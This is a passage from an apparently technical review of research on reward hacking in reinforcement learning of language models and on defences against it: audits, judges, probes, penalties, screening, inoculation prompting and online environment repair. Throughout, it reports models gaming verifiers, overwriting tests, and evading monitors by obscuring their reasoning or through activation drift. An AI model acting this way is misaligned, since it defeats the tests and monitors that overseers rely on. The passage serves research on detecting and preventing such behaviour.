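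However, models trained with this scaling were 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on held-out problems than models trained with audits of the groups with the fewest passes. Models trained with a full audit were within about two points of the selective method, which used 28% as many audits. Because the full audit had the same average correction as the scaled audits, the loss in accuracy came from noise in a few heavily weighted audits.

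A designer can partly test an audit plan before training. Li and colleagues applied each plan to about 1,000 tasks at the starting policy and added up the advantages that hacks would still receive. A negative total predicted that hacking would die out, and a positive one that it would persist. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 that they recorded in advance. The size of the total did not reliably show which plan would work best.

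All these runs used models of 3 or 4 billion parameters and began when hacks were already common, so the method's value against rarer hacks or in longer training is uncertain. The method also depends on acting before hacks dominate. In runs with the weaker penalty, hacks spread to groups in which most rollouts passed, and the method audits those groups last. The researchers also assume that the stronger verifier is reliable. If it misses some hacks, training could push the policy toward them.

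### When the verifier is a judge with a rubric

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often use a judge model that scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A policy can exploit the judge's tastes without improving its answers, and there may be no stricter test to reveal this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem measurable by adding a known bias to a judge. In their environment, CHERRL, the policy receives

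reward = original judge's score + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. Because the researchers recorded both parts of the reward, they could see when the policy began to increase the bonus instead of improving its answers.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on instruction-following and medical tasks began hacking in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The hacking started anywhere from step 68 to step 478, generally sooner if the feature had often accompanied good answers early in training. That makes the earliest hacks hard to recognize, since they can look like ordinary signs of quality. Performance suffered in at least some runs. On a medical benchmark, the model whose judge favored self-praise scored 36.1, compared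 with 47.4 for a model trained without the added bias.

The researchers then built an agent to find when hacking began, using the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the separate parts of the reward. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a possible shortcut and measures how often it appears. If the evidence supports the proposal, the agent narrows its search to the training steps where the shortcut began to spread.

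The better of two versions was off by an average of 20 steps per run, while general coding agents given the same data were off by an average of 33 to 70, depending on the model. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when they could see the scores. A self-congratulatory sentence becomes suspicious only when it spreads through thousands of answers.

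Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run had only one added bias, while a real judge may have many. The agent compares early answers with later ones, so dating the onset after a run is easier than raising an alarm as hacking begins. The reference onset is itself approximate, because it depends on chosen thresholds and on the original judge, which is also a language model.

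### Detection in games and control tasks

In games and simulated robotics, monitors can use numerical records of states, actions and rewards. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors in 15 environments, from Atari games to simulated walking. They have since retitled the paper, and the results described here are from the 2025 version. Two detectors compare the training reward with a separate measure of the true objective, and flag an episode if the ratio between the two is abnormal or their correlation drops sharply. The other four look for unusual reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high or low scores, and interference with the code that computes the reward.

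The combined system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, so about one flag in five was a false positive and the system missed nearly one hack in five. These figures come from 2,156 episodes that three experts labeled with high agreement. Labeling the other 13,091 episodes would have cost too much, so the researchers counted one of these as a hack if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use those episodes to measure accuracy.

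Detectors that compare rewards need a measure of the true objective, which most designers lack. If a designer can easily compute such a measure, it may be better to use it as the reward. Detectors based on unusual behavior do not need one, but they cannot easily distinguish a hack from a creative solution such as AlphaGo's 37th move. If they learn what is normal from a policy that already hacks, they may treat the hacks as normal.

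### Testing a monitor on planted loopholes

A monitor that flags nothing may have missed every hack. To check, a designer can plant loopholes whose use is easy to verify and count how many of the resulting hacks the monitor catches. Running the monitor on the same tasks without the loopholes gives its false positive rate.

EleutherAI built a collection of about 750 coding problems for this kind of research. It includes a secure verifier and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. Some exploits are trivial, while others are difficult even for the best open coding models. The problem descriptions contain enough hints to work out each exploit, disguised as specifications or error messages. Deng and colleagues also recorded hacks at every step of 325 training runs with two planted loopholes, covering more than 19 million rollouts. The impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench serve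 a similar purpose, because a model can only pass them by hacking.

Planted loopholes can also serve as *canaries*, easily hackable problems in an evaluation set that show the designer when a policy starts to hack. But a policy that exploits other loopholes may not exploit the canaries, even if it is able to. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%.

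Natural hacks for such tests can be hard to obtain. EleutherAI's Qwen models learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. In Wong and colleagues' environments, a smaller Qwen model started hacking without such a prompt. The type of loophole may explain the difference, since overwriting a test function is easier than many of EleutherAI's exploits.

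A monitor that catches all 30 hacks in a test on planted loopholes could still miss nearly 10% of hacks of the same kind, at the 95% confidence level. The test is even weaker evidence about other kinds, so a designer should keep some types of exploit out of the monitor's training data and test on those. The designer should also use the planted tasks only for evaluation, or give no reward on them, because otherwise training would teach the policy to hack them.

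### Hack rates that developers report

Xiaomi's figure of under 2% for MiMo-V2.6 was measured during training, but it counts only confirmed hacks. The figure would be much easier to interpret if Xiaomi also published its grader's results on planted loopholes.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, may report hacking rates from evaluations separate from the training environments. Anthropic says its card for Claude Opus 4.6 investigates reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from such separate evaluations. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time without special instructions and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible computer-use tasks, the rates without and with the discouraging prompt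 were 13.3% and 3.8% for Mythos Preview, and 24.0% and 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

These figures allow comparisons between finished models, but they do not show how often either model hacked during training. The rates could be much higher than on ordinary tasks, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to pass. They could also be lower than at some earlier point in training, if later training reduced hacking. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic as evidence that hacks and loopholes during training have begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

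## Withholding reward from detected exploits

By the time a monitor flags a rollout, the verifier has already given it a reward, so the designer has to decide how training should treat that reward. The designer can set it to zero, as Xiaomi did with confirmed hacks when training the models described in *MiMo-V2.6*. Other options are to make the reward negative or to screen the rollout, which leaves it out of the update. All three keep training from reinforcing a detected hack, but they affect the other rollouts in the group differently.

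### One group under each rule

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a task: one correct solution, three hacks and four failures. The verifier gives the solution and the hacks a reward of 1 and the failures 0, and the monitor flags exactly the three hacks. The advantages then depend on what the designer does with the flagged rollouts:

| Treatment of flagged rollouts | Correct solution | Each hack | Each failure |
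|---|---|---|---|
| Reward unchanged | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward set to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Reward set to −1 | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| Screening | +2.00 | No update | −0.50 |

Zeroing the hacks' reward makes them count as ordinary failures. The correct solution is then the only pass, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. A reward of −1 discourages the hacks three times as strongly as zeroing does, but it pulls the group's average below zero. The four failures are then above average, so training makes them more likely. Screening removes the hacks before the algorithm computes the average and standard deviation from the remaining five rollouts, so the hacks have no direct effect on the policy.

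The choice matters more when the group contains no correct solution, as often happens on hard tasks. With three hacks and five failures, each hack would have an advantage of +1.29 if the designer did nothing. After zeroing or screening, every remaining reward is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Only the negative reward still discourages the hacks (advantage −1.29), but it also reinforces the failures (+0.77). In Li and colleagues' audit experiments, hacks remained common when a caught hack received only the reward for an ordinary failure.

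An imperfect monitor can strengthen the hacks it fails to detect. Suppose the monitor makes two mistakes in the original group, flagging the correct solution and missing one hack. After zeroing, the missed hack is the only pass, and its advantage rises from +1 to +2.65. Its advantage is +2 with screening and +1.89 with the negative reward.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

A penalty works only if honest attempts earn more on average than hacks do. The coding environment built by Wong and colleagues has simple enough rewards to calculate when this happens. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests, and the monitor subtracts 3.0 from any rollout it flags. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for hacks and honest attempts, and let s be the share of honest attempts that solve the task. If hacks always pass, the average rewards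 are

hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

Honest work earns more when

a > 1 − s/2.

The monitor therefore has to be more than 82.5% accurate if the policy solves 35% of tasks, and more than 90% accurate if it solves 20%. These thresholds are calculated from the reward values and are not reported in the paper, but the same formulas reproduce the one case the researchers worked out. For a monitor with 90% accuracy and a solve rate of about 35%, they give an average reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The formulas match these figures only if the monitor penalizes 10% of all honest attempts. The researchers refer to 10% of correct attempts, which would raise the honest average to about 1.45, so hacking would still earn less.

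Real monitors make the two kinds of error at different rates. If d is the share of hacks the monitor catches, f its false positive rate and L the size of the penalty, honest work earns more when

L(d − f) > 3(1 − s).

At a solve rate of 35% and a penalty of 3.0, the detection rate has to exceed the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. On validation data, the main judge in the study caught 67.3% of hacks with a false positive rate of 3.5%, a gap of 63.8 points. The probe caught 51% with a false positive rate of 9.6%, a gap of about 41 points. Both gaps are below the threshold even before the policy adapts to the detectors.

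The size of the penalty can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. With a penalty of 1.5, a hack still earns 2.0 under a perfect monitor, while honest work at a 35% solve rate earns 1.55. With a penalty of 6.0, the required gap falls to 32.5 points, which the probe would meet. Screening has no such threshold, because a caught hack carries no penalty and a missed one still earns more than the average honest attempt. Hacking therefore remains attractive unless the monitor catches every hack.

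These formulas describe average rewards, while GRPO compares rollouts within a group. They also treat the monitor's error rates as fixed, which turned out to be the least realistic assumption.

### Penalties and screening across ten seeds

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ten random seeds for each setup. In the coding environment, they trained it for 400 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems, about 20% of which it could solve at the start. They had not trained the model on examples of hacks, and the task description named the function that would run the tests but did not suggest overwriting it.

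A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level. To measure honest performance, the trained model was tested on separate problems with the loophole closed.

In every run without a monitor, the model exploited the loophole. It still did so in most runs when the researchers applied a penalty of 3.0 to rollouts flagged by the judge or the probe. Models trained with the judge ended up slightly better at solving tasks honestly than the starting model, but far worse than models trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe ended up slightly worse than the starting model.

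For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved performance as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Because the simulated monitors erred at random, the policy could not learn to produce responses they would misjudge.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every true hack from the updates, four of the ten runs still ended up hacking. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, a rollout that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count as a hack, so it kept its reward and training reinforced the replacement along with the solution. The habit of replacing tests spread through these rollouts until hacks became common. A designer who uses screening should therefore flag attempts to use an exploit,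 even in rollouts that would have passed without it.

Wong and colleagues had obtained more hopeful results in a December 2025 pilot, which used the same model and loophole but only three seeds and 200 steps. Without intervention, the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems. With perfect labels, penalties reduced the rate to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved more problems honestly than models trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this improvement and suggested that something like attempted hacking may also occur when no loophole exists, or that hacking accompanies poor reasoning in general.

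The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. If four in ten screened runs eventually hack, three runs will all avoid it about 22% of the time by chance. The pilot's runs were also half as long, and hacking was already rising slowly in some screened runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version of the work, still reported that the best interventions matched models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. By November 2026, with more seeds and longer training, the researchers wrote that no method had fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

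The pilot also compared screening with a penalty at equal monitor accuracy. Screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more honest performance, probably because a false positive only shrinks the batch, while a penalty teaches the policy to avoid correct behavior. But hacking emerged in four runs with screening and only one with a penalty. In one screened run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts, which left so few in each update that the hacks it missed gained influence.

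### Policies that learn to satisfy the monitor

Penalizing flagged exploits rewards a policy for avoiding flags, which it can do while still hacking. Baker and colleagues reported an early case in 2025, using monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Citing this work, Wong and colleagues write that penalizing hacks found this way can fail to suppress them and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

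Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, observed the same thing in a newer 4-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter judge read the full output, including the reasoning, and set the reward of flagged rollouts to zero. The penalty failed to stop the hacks, which made up 39.6% of rollouts over 160 steps, compared with 36.9% in a run without a penalty. After step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of the hacks. Among rollouts that passed, the share whose code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%, which made the reasoning less useful to anyone else inspecting it.

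When the same judge was given only the code, without the reasoning or the programmer's comments, hacks fell to 0.25% of rollouts. The share of held-out tasks the policy solved correctly on a single attempt rose to 17.5%, compared with 9.5% without a penalty. But the judge lacked context and mistook 5.6% of valid solutions for hacks, penalizing about 86 valid solutions for every hack it caught. That ratio overstates the problem, because hacks had become so rare that nearly every flag was bound to be a false positive. Still, it shows that a monitor can keep reducing performance long after it has made hacks rare. Lu and colleagues spread 20 runs over almost as many conditions, so each of these results comes from roughly one run.

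Hiding a model's chain of thought from the monitor only partly protects it from becoming obscured. Wong and colleagues mention later evidence that penalties based only on the output can obscure it too. Their own policy wrote no chain of thought, so any evasion had to occur in its answer or its activations.

The policy evaded the probe in two stages. It first found hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Once hacking dominated, the policy's activations shifted so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the original model's activations. The researchers call this shift *representation drift*. It is the more worrying form of evasion because it can't be seen in the text and could also weaken other tools that read the model's activations. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause it, although earlier work had suggested otherwise. The drift stayed mostly in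 and near the layer that the probe monitored.

As the policy trained against the judge, its hacks came to include more surface features that lowered the judge's accuracy without changing what the program did. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. Switching to another judge may therefore reveal less than a designer would hope.

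A more capable judge helped, even though the four judge models were about equally accurate before training. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training. The researchers acknowledge that four judges are too few to establish a general rule.

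*hacktrace* compares a weak monitor with a stronger one. The training reward is R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of that score. The weak monitor was a simple classifier based on word frequencies. At the start of training, it scored a random hack above a random honest pass 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier gave low scores to 339 of 344 hacks, and 46% of passing rollouts used hacks. The hacktrace monitor, which was not used in that training run, flagged 96% of the hacks.

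When the researchers used the hacktrace monitor for the penalty, an 8-billion-parameter model solved tasks honestly in 16% to 17% of attempts, compared with 3% to 6% under plain GRPO. A monitor based on the model's self-report did equally well at first. In longer training with a penalty weight (λ) of 1, cheating fell to 0.0% under the hacktrace penalty but was 50.9% under the self-report penalty. The honest pass rates were 21.3% and 12.5%, respectively. At λ = 0.5, hacktrace did worse than the self-report monitor, so the result depends heavily on the weight.

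These experiments suggest keeping at least one monitor out of the reward and using it only to watch the run. That monitor should be of a different type from the one that sets the penalty, because the judges in the coding environment failed together, while hacktrace still caught what the word classifier missed.

A monitor trained on hacks from the same environment can also resist evasion. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs hacked, and their activations did not drift. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, but the activations in those runs drifted at least as much as they had with the original probe. A large developer could rarely afford to complete a training run just to collect hacks for repeating it.

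### How strong to make the penalty

Wong and colleagues varied how much the monitor influenced the reward. The penalty ranged from half to twice the reward for passing, and the threshold ranged from strict to lenient. They also compared a fixed penalty, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and screening.

With small penalties or a monitor that flagged few hacks, the policy learned to hack without needing to evade detection, because hacking still earned more reward than honest work after the penalty. The earlier arithmetic predicts this for the half-size penalty, even with a perfect monitor. Stronger interventions suppressed hacking more, but those using probes also caused more drift. Screening based on the probe caused no drift, although the policy still found hacks that the probe had always missed. For judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

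In the strongest setting, which used a double-size penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of the runs degenerated, meaning that the model stopped solving problems and returned empty or meaningless answers that the monitor did not flag. This can happen because, when most of the group of eight has a negative reward, an unflagged failure is above average and training reinforces it. In one such run, nearly all the flagged rollouts were false positives, so the policy was learning to avoid the monitor's mistakes. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs, two of which involved a different reward instead of this kind of pressure.

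A run can also look successful while its monitor deteriorates. In one run with a sensitive probe, the policy never took up hacking, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its responses. Over 400 steps, the false positives almost disappeared because the model's activations had drifted. When the researchers then showed the model examples of hacks, the probe caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The designer could have detected this problem by measuring drift directly, but not from the hack rate, the responses or the reward.

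### Easier tasks and better-designed monitors

Mixing in easier problems helped with or without a monitor. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of the same size, on which the starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set. Models trained on the easiest set also scored 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems. Extending these runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

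Raising the solve rate with easier problems would help a monitored run, partly because the monitor could be less accurate. By the break-even formula, the monitor needs an accuracy above 90% at a solve rate of 20%, but only above 75.5% at a solve rate of 49%. Even without a monitor, correct solutions would compete with hacks for reward in more of the groups. Wu and Tang's models relapsed into hacking when honest solutions earned too little. The drawback is that the model gets less practice on difficult problems, which may be the main reason for training.

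The researchers then applied these lessons to their medical and biography environments. In the medical environment, a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned half as much reward as a correct one. In the biography environment, the reward weighted detail twice as heavily as accuracy or quality. The redesigned interventions used easier tasks, a more sensitive threshold, and either a more capable judge or a probe that screened instead of penalizing. The table shows changes in the hack rate compared with unmonitored training.

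| Environment and monitor | Original penalty | Redesigned intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |

In the medical environment, both redesigned monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did not reduce performance, while the probe reduced it by 1.2 points. In the biography environment, the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared in training, and redesigning it helped little. Easier tasks and screening made its results slightly worse.

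The redesigned biography judge stopped the policy from inventing facts on a large scale, but the policy remained less accurate than when it was trained without the loophole. Before training, 23% of the facts it stated were true. After training, the share was 11% in unmonitored runs, 32% with the redesigned judge, and 49% without the loophole.

All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers could label exactly. A larger model might evade monitors more skillfully.

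### A correction based on the model's representations

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, computed the penalty from the policy's own activations, without any examples of hacked code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on everyday subjects. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut direction", which correctly classified all 20 remaining pairs. During training, rollouts' scores along this direction rose as hacking spread, and they tracked hacking more closely than scores along similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

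They then used the score to reduce rewards before GRPO computed the advantages. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's score exceeds its group's average. Rollouts with z ≤ 0 keep their reward, so the policy gains nothing extra from an unusually low score. The others receive either

r − αz (additive) or r × (1 − α·σ(z)) (multiplicative),

where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z, and α sets the strength. Wu and Tang tested both versions on the two small models whose relapse into hacking they had studied. They also tested *generation-time suppression*, which removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes. The table gives the hack rate with the loophole open, followed by the share of test problems solved with it closed.

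| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks / solved |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no correction | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Generation-time suppression | 72.3% / 6.1% | 53.4% / 3.0% |
| Additive correction | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% |
| Multiplicative correction | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| No loophole, no correction | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

The multiplicative version worked best and recovered most of the lost performance. In an environment without the loophole, it lowered the share of problems Phi-4-mini solved only slightly, from 15.2% to 15.0%, and did not change Llama's.

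The researchers call the correction a discount, but at the strength they chose, α = 2, the multiplier 1 − 2σ(z) is never positive. A hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 ends up with about −1.6, so the correction acts as a penalty. At α = 1 the multiplier stays positive and the same hack keeps about 0.9. This difference probably explains much of the drop in Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2. At α = 2, a correct solution with an above-average score also loses at least its whole reward, so it is surprising that the method reduces performance only slightly when there is no loophole.

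It is uncertain whether the direction would withstand longer training. Wu and Tang found that it barely changed in models trained with or without the loophole, but neither model had trained against it. The drift that Wong and colleagues observed appeared when the probe's score affected the reward. Wu and Tang also tested only methods that act on representations, so they did not directly compare these with a judge or an ordinary probe used as a penalty.

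### Limiting how far the policy can change

Some methods need no monitor and discourage the policy from changing too much or too abruptly during training. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared several mitigations in CATCH, a controllable environment for studying reward hacking in coding. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the results, penalties based on the chain of thought collapsed midway through training, and two methods without a monitor, a *χ² occupancy constraint* and *gradient regularization*, reduced coding accuracy. The first limits how far the policy's behavior can depart from that of a reference policy. The second favors parameter settings where small changes have little effect on the reward.

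Lu and colleagues tested a related constraint, a strong penalty for diverging from the starting model, on problems from the same collection. It delayed the onset of hacking from step 72 to step 83, but in the last ten steps about two-thirds of rollouts were hacks with or without it. The penalty discourages divergence whether it leads to an exploit or to better programming, so the policy still reaches the exploit eventually if the penalty is weak and learns less of everything if it is strong.

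### Allowing the exploit in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions but not the reward. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that the exploit is acceptable or even wanted. A model that hacks under such a prompt is following instructions, so it should be less likely to learn that breaking rules earns reward. Developers remove the permission at deployment and hope the model stops hacking.

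The main argument for this approach is that learning to hack can cause harm beyond the training task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learn to hack in training can become misaligned more broadly, and that inoculation prompting reduced this broader misalignment in a large model trained with reinforcement learning. They did not examine whether the model still hacked without the prompt or how much the method reduced performance. Anthropic's later results with Hacker Opus suggest that the broader misalignment may depend on signs of grading.

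Inoculation prompting has a mixed record of reducing hacking itself. In the December 2025 pilot, some inoculated models rarely hacked once the permission was removed, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also caused the largest loss in performance. Designers can only write such a prompt for a loophole they already know about. Earlier experiments were more encouraging, but they used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates fixed examples and cannot discover new exploits.

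*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares the approach with penalties, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned from examples. Every intervention kept hacking below 20%, but penalties preserved honest performance better than inoculation prompting did. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other coding benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a LeetCode collection. Removing hacks from the initial examples kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors penalties because the environment can determine which rollouts are hacks, while a designer with a fallible monitor would face evasion and false positives.

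Inoculation prompting avoids both problems because it needs no monitor that the policy could evade. But the exploit still earns full reward, so on a task where every passing rollout is a hack, training reinforces the hack. The method may limit what else the model learns from hacking, but the model still won't learn to do the task.

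## Repairing the environment while training continues

Penalties and screening leave the loophole open, so the monitor has to catch the exploit every time the policy uses it. Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested *online environment repair*, which closes the loophole instead. The rollout that reveals a loophole keeps its reward, and the system then patches the environment so that the exploit earns nothing later. They compare this to extinction in psychology, where a learned behavior fades once it stops being rewarded.

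### From a flagged rollout to a patched environment

Each environment has a written task, a workspace, a verifier and usually a reference solution. The task stays fixed, while patches produce new versions of the workspace and verifier. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The system activates any patches that are due and samples 16 rollouts for each of 16 tasks.
2. The current verifier scores the rollouts, and GRPO uses these scores unchanged.
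3. Detectors examine the rollouts that passed. The system stores unflagged ones as honest solutions and puts flagged ones in a repair queue with the evidence.
4. A 32-billion-parameter language model proposes a patch for each case in the queue and gets up to three tries.
5. If a patch passes three checks, called gates, it takes effect at the next step or after a set delay.

The detectors ignore the policy's reasoning. If suspicious reasoning triggered repairs, the system would close openly described exploits sooner than disguised ones, which would indirectly favor disguise. The detectors look only at what the code does:

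- changes to tests or other grading code
- reads of data files or environment variables that could hold answers
- interference with the test run or with the comparison of outputs
- different results when the system reruns the code in a clean environment
- disagreement among passing programs on new inputs, a check called *differential fuzzing* that the researchers used only for weak tests

The repair model chooses from seven kinds of change. Six restrict the environment, for example by running the verifier in a separate process, making tests read-only or moving answers out of the workspace. The seventh adds tests, for which the model writes new inputs and the reference solution produces the expected outputs.

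A patch must then pass all three gates:

- **The task is unchanged.** The description, function signatures and existing scored tests must stay intact, and the patch may not skip any tests.
- **The exploit fails.** Every rollout that triggered the repair must fail in the patched environment.
- **Legitimate solutions still pass.** The system runs the reference solution and the stored honest rollouts.

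Running the exploit avoids the judge errors that Rajan found in model-written repairs. Even among new tests that did not fail on the reference repair, the judge wrongly reported an exploit as blocked in 16 of the 42 cases where running the code gave a clear answer.

Environments often share a layout, so the system can also apply a successful structural patch to similar environments. In those environments, the patch only has to pass the checks on the task and on legitimate solutions, because the system may not have an exploit to replay there. The standard version identifies similar environments by the designer's labels. Another version compares file permissions and test structure, and treats two environments as similar if these features overlap by at least 95%.

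### What a patch does to the exploit's advantage

Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains two correct solutions, five hacks and nine failures, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Before the repair, the solutions and hacks each have an advantage of +1.13. After it, the same hacks fail and their advantage drops to −0.38, while the solutions' advantage rises to +2.65. A penalty that set the hacks' rewards to zero would have the same effect only if the monitor caught all five, whereas the repaired verifier rejects the exploit whether or not a monitor recognizes it.

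As with a penalty that sets rewards to zero, this discourages the exploit only if the group also contains a correct solution.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the method creates no immediate incentive for the policy to disguise its reasoning. Suppose two rollouts run the same code but explain it differently. Let r be the verifier's reward, and let M be 1 if a monitor flags the rollout and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty that reduces the reward to r(1 − M) favors whichever explanation the monitor is less likely to flag. With online repair, both rollouts earn r, so the update favors neither explanation.

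The proof covers a single training step and only the wording around the code. A penalty based on the same execution evidence would not depend on the wording either, so the proof does not show that repair is better than such a penalty. With either method, an exploit that the detectors miss still earns reward.

### Why a false alarm should be harmless

Unlike a penalty, online repair takes no reward from an honest rollout flagged by mistake, so a false alarm can do harm only through a bad patch. Lu and colleagues argue that the gates will reject any such patch. If the flagged program is correct, the second gate accepts a patch only if it makes that program fail, while the third accepts it only if other correct programs pass. If the verifier treats all correct programs alike, no patch can do both, so the repair model uses up its three tries and the environment stays unchanged.

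The argument assumes that any patch that preserves the task gives the same verdict on every correct program. This assumption can fail when a task has several acceptable outputs.

Suppose the task is to list all pairs of numbers that add up to a target, in any order, and the original verifier ignores order. The reference solution and the stored honest rollouts all happen to return sorted lists. Another correct program returns the pairs in the order it finds them, and a detector flags it for reading a harmless settings file. The repair model then requires outputs to match the reference output exactly, a change it is allowed to make. The patch passes all three gates because it leaves the written task and existing tests unchanged, rejects the flagged program, and accepts the reference solution and stored rollouts. After that, correct programs that return the pairs in another order receive no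 reward.

Similar mismatches occur in real training data. Among the rewarded patches that behaved differently from the reference repair, Rajan found 15 harmless ones that followed the written task more closely than the reference did. A new test based on the reference's output could reject these better patches. Zhong and colleagues' hardened KernelBench verifier also accepted its reference program but rejected every other legitimate solution.

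No such failure occurred in Lu and colleagues' experiment. They checked 29,709 valid rollouts from two runs and found that 448 false alarms had triggered repair attempts. The causes were harmless code hooks and programs that exceeded the clean environment's 8-second time limit (the verifier's limit was 30 seconds). The gates rejected every resulting patch. This is encouraging, but most tasks were programming problems that probably have one correct output for each input, which suits the assumption.

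The argument also does not cover patches copied to similar environments, because these skip the second gate. In the main run, 341 of 352 accepted patches were copies. The system can also store an undetected hack as an honest solution, and the third gate then rejects any patch that would block it.

### The comparison on 256 repositories

In the original CATCH environment, every task has the same layout, so one patch could secure them all. Lu and colleagues therefore built eight groups of 32 Python repositories with different loopholes, including editable tests, exposed answers and editable comparison code. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 hacks, then trained it with GRPO for 160 steps, during which each repository came up about ten times.

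They then tested each trained model on 120 new tasks with the loopholes still open. An auditor that the training system could not access decided which solutions were correct. *Pass@8* is the share of tasks with at least one correct solution in eight tries. Penalties, screening, quarantine and repair all used the same four detectors, without differential fuzzing. Quarantine means removing a task from training once a detector flags a rollout on it.

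| Measure | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | Correct on a single try | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
| Quarantine | 44.6% | 89.4% | 9.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalty (reward set to 0) | 0.14% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 38.3% |
| Screening | 0.23% | 0.1% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| Repair, each task separately | 0.30% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 44.2% |
| Repair, with spreading | 0.06% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 46.7% |

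Before reinforcement learning, the model had a Pass@8 of 24.2%. Repair with spreading raised this to 46.7%, or 56 of the 120 tasks, compared with 48 tasks solved with screening and 46 with the penalty. About 25 of the 40,960 training rollouts in the repair run were hacks. The result without any defense is weaker evidence of lost skill, because a model that hacks in 83% of its attempts rarely tries to solve the problem.

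The penalty reduced performance because of false positives. It removed the reward from more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, and most of those valid solutions were programs that were correct but slow.

Lu and colleagues' explanation for the result of screening is less convincing. They report that 18.2% of groups in the screening run provided no learning signal, and they attribute this to exploits dominating the hard tasks. But 18.2% is about 466 groups, and the run's hack rate implies only about 94 hacks in total. Most of these groups must therefore have lost their signal for another reason, such as false positives or tasks where every rollout failed.

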